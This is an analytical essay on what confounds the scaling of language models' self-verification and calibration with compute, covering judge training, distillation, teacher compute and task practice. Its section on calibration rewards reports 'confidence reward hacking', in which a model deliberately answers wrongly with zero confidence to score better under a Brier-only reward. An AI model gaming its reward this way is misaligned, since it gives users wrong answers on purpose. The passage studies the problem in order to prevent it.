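Training on verdicts improved judgement at every model size, and the resulting models solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. They also used fewer tokens, with the 7-billion-parameter judge using about a quarter as many as its counterpart trained to solve problems. Training to solve problems did not improve judging as much, so the two skills do not always improve together.

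Another baseline, which mixed both rewards within each training step, solved fewer problems than alternating training at all three model sizes. The largest model solved 37.2% of problems with mixed rewards and 40.3% with alternating training.

The better verdicts slightly improved answer selection. When the smallest model was trained as a judge, adding its own verdicts to a majority vote over 32 answers raised its accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems. When the model was trained to solve problems instead, adding verdicts lowered its accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%.

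In the table, the largest model judged 18.9 points more accurately than the smallest before this training, and 7.2 points more accurately after all three had trained as judges. The training therefore removed well over half of the apparent advantage of size. If developers train only their larger models to check their work, a chart of self-verification against pretraining compute will exaggerate what pretraining contributed. The chart will understate it if developers use checking practice to make up for small models' weaknesses.

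The estimate comes from only three models and one subject. Chen and colleagues report plain accuracy for these judgements, so some of the smallest model's improvement may come from a better balance between accepting and rejecting.

### Training calibration directly

Developers can also reward a model for stating an accurate level of confidence. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the confidence that the model states. One reward is

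z − (z − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is highest when its reported confidence c equals p, and that maximum is p². The reward therefore favors both reporting confidence accurately and finding answers that are more likely to be right.

Rewarding calibration alone would not work as well. With only the Brier term, a model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence gets −0.25 on average, while one that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence gets 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and find that it can happen on real datasets. Adding the reward for correctness prevents it, as long as the Brier term does not have more weight than correctness.

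In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) built on the combined reward. Their model outputs a confidence level for its reasoning as well as for its answer. The reward includes a penalty for any difference between the two confidence levels when the answer is right, and for confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and compared this method, RL-ARC, with a reward for correctness alone. The other tasks in the table are reasoning and factual questions unlike the training problems.

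| Model and training | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths Brier | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, AUROC | Other tasks, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 41.2% | 0.58 | 0.54 | 43.5% | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Correctness reward | 56.9% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 55.6% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
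| Correctness reward | 66.6% | 0.66 | 0.31 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.13 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.23 |

Rewarding correctness alone reduced Qwen2.5's calibration error on mathematics from 0.54 to 0.40 because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high. Adding accuracy to calibration error implies an average confidence of about 95% before training and 97% after it. The same training pushed AUROC below chance. Training with RL-ARC gave nearly the same accuracy with a calibration error of 0.18.

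For Qwen2.5, much of this improvement amounts to learning a suitable overall level of confidence. A model that is right 47.3% of the time and always states 47.3% confidence has a Brier score of 0.249, slightly better than RL-ARC's 0.26 on the other tasks. RL-ARC's AUROC on those tasks is 0.54, which means it has little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Qwen3 learned more from the training, with its AUROC on mathematics rising from 0.51 to 0.83 and its Brier score reaching 0.13, against 0.22 for the best constant guess. The same training can teach one model to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and another mostly to lower its confidence. These two models differ in too many ways to tell whether pretraining compute explains the different results.

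### Whether training amplifies what is already there

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Emergence to Control* that base models already re-examine their work, though rarely. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model did so in about 0.6% of cases on MATH500. The rate rose to 18.6% when the researchers gave it the opening of a reasoning model's solution, cut off just before that model reconsidered its work. A version fine-tuned on R1's reasoning re-examined its work nearly every time. Post-training seems to have made an existing behaviour common.

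How often a base model reflects may also affect what it learns later. Gandhi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Both models did poorly at first, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already verified its steps and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. Llama matched Qwen after reinforcement learning when the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of these behaviours, even examples that ended in wrong answers. Fine-tuning it on filler text of the same length did not help.

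Scale had some influence on these habits, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model showed more of them than the 3-billion one, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed more than either. Compute is therefore only one source of the behaviour that reinforcement learning amplifies. If larger base models within a family check more often, the same post-training may help them more, and the gain would then come from pretraining and post-training together.

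A model's habit of checking is distinct from the accuracy of its judgement. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated the two by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Fourteen models without reasoning training recovered from the error 64.5% less often, on average, when it was in their own response. Appending the word "Wait" removed most of this difference, as did fine-tuning on only 5,306 examples of error correction, so the models could correct these errors but usually did not do so unprompted.

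The models did far worse on mistakes they had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise most of the rest, in which case more willingness to check would not have helped.

The amount of training also differs. A few thousand examples were enough to bring out the habit of correcting errors, which suggests that the models had already learned it in pretraining. Chen and colleagues' judges trained on about 128,000 marked solutions (1,000 batches of 128), so their better verdicts are much weaker evidence that they already had the ability after pretraining.

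## How learning from a larger model affects the comparison

In distillation, a student model learns partly from the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student may then judge its answers in ways that its own pretraining would not have produced. Developers use distillation mostly for their smaller models, so a chart of self-verification against compute can mix the effect of size with the effect of distillation.

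### What a student can learn from its teacher

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the single token that came next in the text. Developers can instead have the student match the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, gives the loss for this as

−Σ P_T(x) log P_S(x)

where P_T(x) and P_S(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x after the same text, and the sum runs over the tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes this as a richer signal than the teacher's written output alone. If a sentence continues with "Paris", the ordinary target gives no hint that "Lyon" would have been more plausible than "banana", but a teacher's probabilities do.

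Matching probabilities also passes on the teacher's confidence. If an answer is right 70% of the time but the teacher assigns it a probability of 90%, the student minimizes its loss by also assigning 90%, whereas training on real text would push the student towards 70%.

A student can also learn a suitable level of confidence without the knowledge behind it. Suppose the teacher is 95% sure of "yes" on half of a set of questions and 95% sure of "no" on the other half, and the student cannot tell the halves apart. The student's loss is lowest when it gives each answer 50% every time. If half the right answers are "yes", the student is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. The Gemma 3 4B base model, which had a teacher, resembles this student, since its P(True) scores were well calibrated but their Brier score was no better than that of a constant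 guess. Ordinary pretraining could produce the same result, so the teacher may not be the reason.

The other main form of distillation is fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote. If the text includes many sampled answers to each question, the student would learn much the same averages as before. If it includes only one or a few, the student may learn to write as firmly as the teacher even on questions the student would get wrong. The student can also learn to write "let me check" without being able to find the mistake. The habit of checking clearly transfers, since fine-tuning on R1's reasoning made a small Qwen2.5 model recheck its work nearly every time.

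Alibaba used both forms to train its smaller Qwen3 models (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The student first trained on answers from larger models. It then wrote its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards those that a larger Qwen3 model gave for the same text. This second phase therefore covers the student's own mistakes. If the teacher gives a high probability to a correction after a wrong step, the student can learn to correct itself where it tends to go wrong. This seems the most direct way to pass on error detection as well as the style of checking, but the description of the method does not show that it happens.

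### Which models had a teacher

Four families that often appear in studies of calibration and self-verification include distilled models:

| Family | Distilled sizes | Stage | Teacher | What the student learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | All (1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | Pretraining and post-training | Undisclosed | Token probabilities in pretraining |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B | Post-training | Larger Qwen3 models | Written answers, then token probabilities |
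| Llama 3.2 | 1B and 3B | Pretraining | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Token probabilities |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | All | Post-training | DeepSeek-R1 | Written reasoning |

Testing Gemma 3's base models does not remove the teacher's influence, because Google used distillation in pretraining at every size (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). For each token, Google sampled 256 entries from the teacher's distribution over a vocabulary of about 262,000 and set the probability of all other entries to zero. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's pretraining and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, which suggests, but does not confirm, that Gemma 4 also had a teacher.

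In Qwen3, the second-phase teacher was either the 32-billion-parameter model or the 235-billion-parameter one. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-phase procedure for the small models in Alibaba's later vision family. Davidson and colleagues, who reviewed the training of several open model families, note that Qwen3's documentation mentions distillation only in post-training. The Qwen3 base models are therefore better suited than the post-trained ones to testing the effect of pretraining compute.

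Meta built the two smallest Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing parts of the network) and then using distillation to recover the lost performance. The 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions instead add image processing to Llama 3.1 models, whose language parameters Meta left unchanged (Meta, *Llama 3.2*, 2024).

These differences can change the training recipe partway through a range of model sizes. The dense Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B all went through distillation, but a comparison between the finished 8B and 32B models is between a student and one of its possible teachers. The same problem arises when researchers use Llama 3.2 to add smaller models to the Llama 3.1 family. For example, Gandhi and colleagues compared checking habits in the 70B Llama 3.1 base model and a 3B Llama 3.2 base model that had been pruned and trained by distillation.

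Gemma 3 is more uniform because every size learned from a teacher model. But if Google used the same teacher for all of them, it was far larger relative to the 1-billion-parameter student than to the 27-billion-parameter one.

Song and colleagues found their original trend in older base models, and the table includes none of those model families. Distillation is therefore a weaker objection to their result than to comparisons of newer small models, although developers do not always disclose distillation.

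### Counting the teacher's compute

Google trained Gemma 3 4B on 4 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule its own pretraining took

6 × (4 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOPs

Suppose its undisclosed teacher had 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training that teacher would have taken 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, about 66 times as much. The teacher also has to process the student's text to supply the target probabilities. This needs only the forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token:

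2 × (7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^12) = 5.6 × 10^23 FLOPs

Running the teacher would thus take nearly six times as much compute as training the student. In general, the ratio is the teacher's size divided by three times the student's size, so running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher is more than three times as large.

The choice of figure also changes how far apart models are on the compute axis. The table shows Gemma 3 27B, which trained on 14 trillion tokens, with the same hypothetical teacher.

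| Compute included | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | 27B relative to 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own pretraining | 9.6 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 24 times |
| Also running the teacher | 6.6 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 6.4 times |
| Also training the teacher | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.5 times |

If the larger model scored 10 points higher on a self-verification test, the slope would be about 7 points per tenfold increase in compute with the first figure, 12 with the second and 56 with the third.

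In practice, running the teacher can take much less compute. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the model card for the two small Llama 3.2 models, lists 86,000 GPU-hours for producing the teachers' outputs and 833,000 for training. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 86,000 hours allow up to 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Running a 70-billion-parameter teacher over all 9 trillion tokens would take four times as many, so the larger teacher probably processed only part of the text.

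Pruning also contributes compute that the smaller model's own training total leaves out. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama took at most about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOPs, but its starting parameters came from an 8-billion-parameter model whose training had already taken about 7.2 × 10^23.

The compute figure to plot depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst testing whether a model's own pretraining compute improves its judgement needs the student's own figure, with the teacher recorded as part of the recipe. A developer who already has a teacher needs to add the compute used to run it. A developer starting from nothing also needs to add the compute used to train the teacher, though this can be divided among several students. Even the full total does not make a distilled model comparable with one trained directly, because a FLOP used on the teacher may not improve the student as much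 as a FLOP used on the student itself.

Whether the teacher is a confounder or a mediator depends on the question. The teacher is a mediator if the question is what a laboratory gains from a larger total budget, because part of the money goes to a better teacher, which then improves the students. It is a confounder if the question is about the student's own compute, because training a 4-billion-parameter model for longer does not give it a teacher.

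Distillation can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose ten times more compute adds 2 points to self-verification, and only the smaller of two models was distilled from a teacher. If distillation adds 3 points to the smaller model's score, the larger model will score 1 point lower and compute will appear harmful. If distillation instead lowers the smaller model's score by 3 points, for instance by teaching it a confident style without the knowledge to match, the larger model will lead by 5 points and the comparison will overstate the benefit of compute.

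Comparisons across developers can have the opposite bias from comparisons within a family. A laboratory with a large budget may have both larger students and better teachers, so a helpful teacher would make the slope too steep. But the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* mentions a common finding that small models learn better from smaller teachers. Google's researchers suspect that, in those studies, the regularisation from a weaker teacher, which limits overfitting, outweighed the benefit of a better one. An analyst correcting for distillation therefore cannot assume that more teacher compute always helps.

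### Size tiers of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and three of Google's Gemini 3 on S&P 500 closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, they asked the model to supply the value and to judge each of two statements, one with the right value and one with an altered value. The researchers wrote the statements, so this is not strictly self-verification, but every model judged the same kinds of facts with the same share of true statements.

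The table gives their results at low reasoning effort, in per cent. Verification accuracy is the average of the two columns to its right, so guessing would score 50. The gap is verification accuracy minus the share of facts the model could supply itself.

| Model | Facts supplied | Verification accuracy | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
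| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 82 | 64 | 28 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 | 63 | 71 | 54 | 33 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 | 39 | 49 | 29 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 82 | 83 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 89 | 75 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 78 | 56 | 31 |

As the models get smaller, they get worse at both supplying facts and verifying them, but the gap widens because their ability to supply facts falls faster. A model that knew none of the facts and judged every statement by coin toss would have a gap of 50 points, wider than any in the table. The gap that Song and colleagues measure can move in the opposite direction. It would be zero for this model, because filtering answers at random does not improve their accuracy on average.

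Davidson and colleagues' *verification utility*, which subtracts the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, is a better measure. It falls from 23 points to −11 for Nano in GPT 5.4, and from 33 to 17 in Gemini 3. Nano's value is negative because it accepted false statements more often than true ones (71% against 49%). Missing knowledge alone should leave a model near 50% accuracy, so Nano may also have mishandled the question format.

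Smaller Gemini models were also more likely to accept statements. Davidson and colleagues measure this as the share of true statements accepted minus the share of false ones rejected, which is zero for a model that accepts half of all statements. This difference rose from −1 point in Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14 in Flash and 22 in Flash Lite. It hardly changed in GPT 5.4, where it was 18 in the two larger models and 20 in Nano.

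At medium reasoning effort, the pattern reversed. The tendency to accept statements rose from 29 to 49 to 52 points as the GPT models got smaller, while Gemini showed no steady rise (2, 13 and 0). The gap was wider in smaller models at both settings, but any link between size and leniency depends on how much the models reason before answering.

Davidson and colleagues attribute the differences between sizes to distillation. Their appendix marks the two smaller models in each family as distilled but cites no source. The sizes also differ in other ways. Flash Lite stores its parameters as 4-bit numbers, which can reduce accuracy. Nano refused most requests for facts on the less widely covered topics, which Davidson and colleagues think was likely a choice made in post-training. A refusal counts as a failure to supply the fact, so it widens the gap without any change in judgement.

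They also found that the smaller models rarely supplied a fact that the largest model in the family had missed, and they interpret this as distillation passing on roughly a subset of the larger model's facts. Small models trained on similar text without a teacher might show the same overlap. The experiment included no such models, so it shows how these products differ by size but cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of size.

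If distillation weakened verification in the smaller models, the curve of verification accuracy against compute would be too steep. The curve of the gap against compute would slope downward, making the smallest models look like the best verifiers.

### A student that could not rank its answers

Phalod compared models of similar size with very different training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.463 when judging its answers to ARC-Challenge and 0.494 on TruthfulQA, both slightly below chance. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model reached 0.886 and 0.667 on the same tests. The small difference in size cannot plausibly explain these gaps, so something in the training recipe, or in how well the test suited each model, must matter.

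The test gave DeepSeek's distilled model no opportunity to reason, although the model had learned to reason at length before answering. Phalod scored each answer option by the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to it, took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer, and then measured the probability of "True" as the next token. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 27.8%, close to chance for four options, while Qwen's was 60.2%.

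The AUROC was probably low because the one-token verdict did not draw on whatever judgement the model had. Yoon and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their larger distilled model reasoned before rating its confidence and ranked its TriviaQA answers no worse than a comparable instruct model did. Low accuracy alone does not explain the low AUROC, because a good verifier could still separate lucky guesses from mistakes.

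Phalod does not claim a mechanism, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of distillation because the two models also come from different pretrained families. Adding the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model would have helped, because it shares the distilled model's pretraining. In a study where only the small models had learned to reason from a teacher, a one-token test like this would probably make the estimated slope against pretraining compute too steep, while a test that let every model reason before answering could make it too shallow.

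Within Qwen2.5, the larger model did show better judgement. On ARC-Challenge, AUROC rose from 0.765 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.886 at 7 billion. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 0.548 to 0.667 with the default checking prompt but only from 0.620 to 0.665 with an alternative wording. Two sizes can't establish a trend, but this comparison avoids the large difference in training recipe between Qwen and DeepSeek's model.

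### When a model is its own teacher

Models can also learn from their own answers if they can tell which ones are worth learning from. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tested this with three sizes of Qwen3. Each model wrote eight solutions per question and checked them without access to the right answers. It first tried to work out the question from the solution and compared the result with the original. It then checked the solution's facts and logic, and finally whether the solution was correct. Each check ran five times, and the model trained only on solutions that passed every time.

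Lee and Liang also used the same checks, without further training, to select an answer to each test problem. This is closer to an ordinary test of self-verification. The table shows average results, in percentage points, on two mathematics contests, two science benchmarks and two code benchmarks.

| Qwen3 model | Maths accuracy before | Maths gain from training | Maths gain from selection alone | Science gain from training | Code gain from training |
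|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 4B | 49.3 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 8B | 52.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The gains rose steadily with model size only in code. In mathematics and science, the 4-billion-parameter model gained most. Dividing the mathematics gains by the room left for improvement does not produce a steady rise either, since selection alone then gives gains of about 2%, 14% and 11%. Each contest has only a few dozen problems, so the difference between the two larger models may be noise, but the results do not support a simple rule that self-checking helps more as compute increases.

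Verification did contribute to the gains. The 4-billion-parameter model got worse after training on its unfiltered solutions to coding problems but improved after training on filtered ones. In mathematics, replacing the three-stage check with a plain question about correctness reduced the average gain from 8.4 to 4.9 points.

However, the gain from training depends on what the model can still learn from the questions as well as on its judgement. Lee and Liang suggest that weak models may struggle to write or recognise good solutions, while strong ones may already solve many of the questions. A fixed set of questions could therefore understate the effect of compute at the upper end.

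Lee and Liang used no external teacher, but they started from post-trained Qwen3 models, and Alibaba had already distilled all three sizes from larger models. Some of the judgement each model used to select its own training data may have come from those larger models. If the distillation helped the smallest models most, it would also flatten the trend with size. Repeating the experiment with the Qwen3 base models would remove that influence, but the smallest might then fail to follow the checking instructions, which would steepen the trend.

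## Training data: task practice, quality and contamination

Base models trained without a teacher still differ in the pretraining text their developers chose, and some kinds of text can directly improve self-verification scores. For GSM8K, *task practice* means other school word problems with answers, in a format much like the test's. *Examples of checking* are passages in which a writer tests a step, finds a mistake and corrects it. *Contamination* means that the training data includes GSM8K's own test questions or answers. Only contamination breaks the rules of benchmarking, but all three can change a score while adding almost nothing to pretraining compute.

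### Task practice in base models

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes several ways base models get task practice. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and the developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta gave Gemma and Llama 3 practice less directly, by using benchmark results to choose their pretraining mixtures. Examples of checking can enter the data without developers choosing to include them, because some mathematical web pages contain corrected mistakes.

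Song and colleagues tested base models to keep post-training out of the comparison, but Qwen-1.5, the family with the most sizes in their study, had instruction data in its pretraining. Its models were also trained on different amounts of text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list 2.4 trillion tokens for the models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, and 4 trillion for those with 7 and 14 billion. If instruction data made up the same share of both, the larger models had two-thirds more task practice. In Qwen-2, the smallest model was trained on more text than the next two sizes, with 12 trillion tokens for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 7 trillion for the other two. Task practice can therefore rise or fall with model size within a single family.

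### Newer and older models at equal compute

To measure how much task practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. They estimated compute with the 6ND rule and fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point on the log scale where accuracy starts to rise above guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal compute. The cutoff is November 2023 because technical reports from late 2023 onwards begin to mention using instruction data and similar practices. Moving it to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results.

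They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data and repeated the test. For MMLU, the practice data were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The table gives each difference in percentage points at equal compute.

| Comparison | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
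| Older models with and without added practice | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Models trained on English and Chinese, and mainly on English | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |

None of the differences that remain after fine-tuning is statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the practice than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already received much of it.

The second row comes from a controlled experiment using only the older models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of these models for one pass through the practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies gained an advantage like that of the newer models, and further practice for both copies and originals removed it. In a related test, a classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score could tell newer models from older ones 74% of the time. When the older models had received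 practice, it did little better than guessing.

In the third row, the difference between models grouped by language also disappeared once every model had the same task practice. Without that comparison, an analyst might have wrongly concluded that Chinese text improves mathematical reasoning.

Unequal task practice exaggerated the differences between the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 model families and hid the benefit of compute within Pythia. Pythia's training data was the Pile, a curated collection that probably contains little task data. Llama 2's was mostly web text, which may contain more, and Qwen 1.5's included instruction data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 outperformed the other two families at any given level of compute, while every Pythia model scored at chance, so scaling Pythia appeared to have no effect. After the same fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same line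 when performance was plotted against compute.

Practice also lowered the compute at which the older models began to do better than guessing on MMLU, from about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs to 5.6 × 10^20 after 64,000 practice examples. A linear fit to log compute explained 63% of the variation in accuracy without practice and 95% with it. The smallest models in *Mind the Gap*, which gained nothing from checking their answers, may likewise have lacked practice at checking.

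### Practice or leaked questions

Leaked test questions could also explain why newer models did better, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues varied the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. In this format, newer and older models differed by only 0.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Changing MMLU to the cloze format cut the newer models' lead to 0.8 points. Leaked answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better mainly at answering lettered questions.

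The same could happen with self-verification, because P(True) and Song and colleagues' multiple-choice check also make the model choose between fixed labels. A model with more practice at choosing between labels may score better on these checks without being better at judging whether an answer is correct.

The adjustment removed less of the newer models' lead on two harder tests. The lead fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest level of MATH. The practice data may have suited these tests less well. For instance, it consisted mostly of questions with four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Newer models may also have a real advantage on hard problems. An advantage of several points remains possible even on GSM8K, where a separate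 causal analysis estimated the advantage that practice does not explain at 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2.

The method also assumes that practice has diminishing returns. Suppose one model has seen 1,000 relevant examples and another has seen 50,000. Giving both another 100,000 reduces the ratio between them from 50 to about 1.5. The remaining difference still affects the comparison unless scores have levelled off by then. Older models caught up with newer ones after the fine-tuning, which is some evidence that scores had levelled off.

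More compute can itself increase task practice, because a larger training set is likely to contain more task-like text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues allow for this in their causal model. Equal fine-tuning removes both this part of compute's effect and the differences in practice that developers chose. The part due to compute matters for a funding decision.

### Applying the adjustment to self-verification

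Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 when every model first trained on each benchmark's own practice data. A single underlying factor then accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. All 24 benchmarks test answering or classification, and no study seems to have applied the method to self-verification, so it is unknown whether a model's ability to judge its own answers would follow the same factor.

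The nearest evidence is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which training three sizes of Qwen2.5 as judges removed well over half of the largest model's lead over the smallest. Training the same models to solve problems did not bring a matching gain in judgement, so the practice data for such a study would have to include graded solutions as well as problems. Chen and colleagues used instruct models from one family, whereas a test of the compute claim needs base models from several. It could proceed as follows:

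1. Choose base models with known pretraining compute, and collect problems written after the newest of them finished training.
2. Have a fixed group of other models write solutions to a separate set of practice problems. Grade the solutions with a program and keep equal numbers of right and wrong ones for each problem.
3. Fine-tune every model on these graded solutions, in the format of the later test, until more practice no longer improves its verdicts.
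4. Test each model before and after the fine-tuning, both on a shared set of new solutions and on its own answers, and compare the slopes against log compute.

If the slope fell from 5 points per tenfold increase in compute to 3, unequal practice would account for the other 2.

Training on the labels "correct" and "incorrect" can shift a model's confidence, so the researchers should compare rankings of answers as well as verdicts. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data to model outputs, is a useful template for recording the verdicts. It tests self-verification on the same data splits as answering and counts how many right answers and how many wrong answers the model accepts and rejects. Its headline measure is plain accuracy, but researchers can calculate balanced accuracy from these four counts.

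Heavy practice would also slightly change what the score measures. It would reflect how well a model can learn to check answers, which Zhang and colleagues call its "potential", so a base model with poor judgement but a great capacity to learn would do well. This potential may be more interesting for the claim about compute, but it would be of little use for predicting how reliably a model checks its work when someone downloads and uses it.

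### Examples of checking in pretraining text

Besides giving a model practice with verdicts, pretraining can teach it the habit of checking its work through text in which people check theirs. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical pretraining text, for passages in which the writer verifies a result or abandons a failing approach. Such passages were rare, even though both collections are meant to teach mathematical reasoning. A developer who happened to include more of them could therefore change how often a model checks its work.

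The researchers tested this by continuing the pretraining of Llama-3.2-3B, the base model that had done much worse than Qwen2.5-3B when both learned the number puzzle Countdown through reinforcement learning. They sorted OpenWebMath documents into a set with plenty of checking, backtracking and similar habits, and a control set with very little. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then rewrote each document as a question, some thoughts and an answer. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each set, then put both copies through the same reinforcement learning.

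The Llama model trained on text with frequent checking caught up with Qwen on the puzzle and kept checking its work throughout. The control model improved little and behaved much like the original. Both training sets had the same format and length, and the same Qwen model had rewritten both, so the difference most likely comes from the habits in the text.

By the 6ND rule, this extra pretraining took

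6 × (3 × 10^9) × (8.3 × 10^6) ≈ 1.5 × 10^17 FLOPs

or about a millionth of the compute that had gone into training the model. On a chart against pretraining compute, the two versions of Llama would sit at the same point. Text seen at the end of pretraining may have more influence than the same text scattered through trillions of tokens, so the experiment does not show that such small differences in an ordinary mixture would matter as much. It does make data a plausible explanation for differences in checking between families with similar compute.

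The experiment measured how often the models checked their work and how well they then learned one puzzle, but not how accurate their checks were. Increasing model size does not necessarily make up for missing examples, since even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model rarely backtracked.

### Mathematics, Sudoku and trivia

Song and colleagues tested self-verification on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, each with a single solution. Only the largest models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and the 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, gained much, while far smaller models gained from checking their answers to mathematics problems. The result was surprising because, for Sudoku in general, checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in, so one might expect a large gain. The researchers suggest that familiarity with checking could explain it.

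The Qwen-2 figures show how abrupt the change was:

| Qwen-2 model | Puzzles solved | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 | −0.15% |
| 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 | −0.61% |
| 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 | −0.01% |
| 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 | 20.81% |

Song and colleagues think that most models' pretraining data included examples of checking mathematics but not of checking Sudoku. A small model could then judge a solution to a word problem by following learned patterns, but it would have to work out how to check a Sudoku grid, which takes more reasoning ability than it has. If so, compute matters most where the training data offers little help, and the smoother trend in mathematics reflects both compute and practice.

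They call their analysis largely post hoc, and they did not measure how much checking of either kind the training data contained. The small models also produced few right answers for the filter to select. The smallest model averaged less than one right answer per puzzle in 128 attempts. Training models of every size to check Sudoku grids would help decide between the explanations, especially if all the models then judged the same set of completed grids. If the small models lacked practice, they should improve a great deal with this training.

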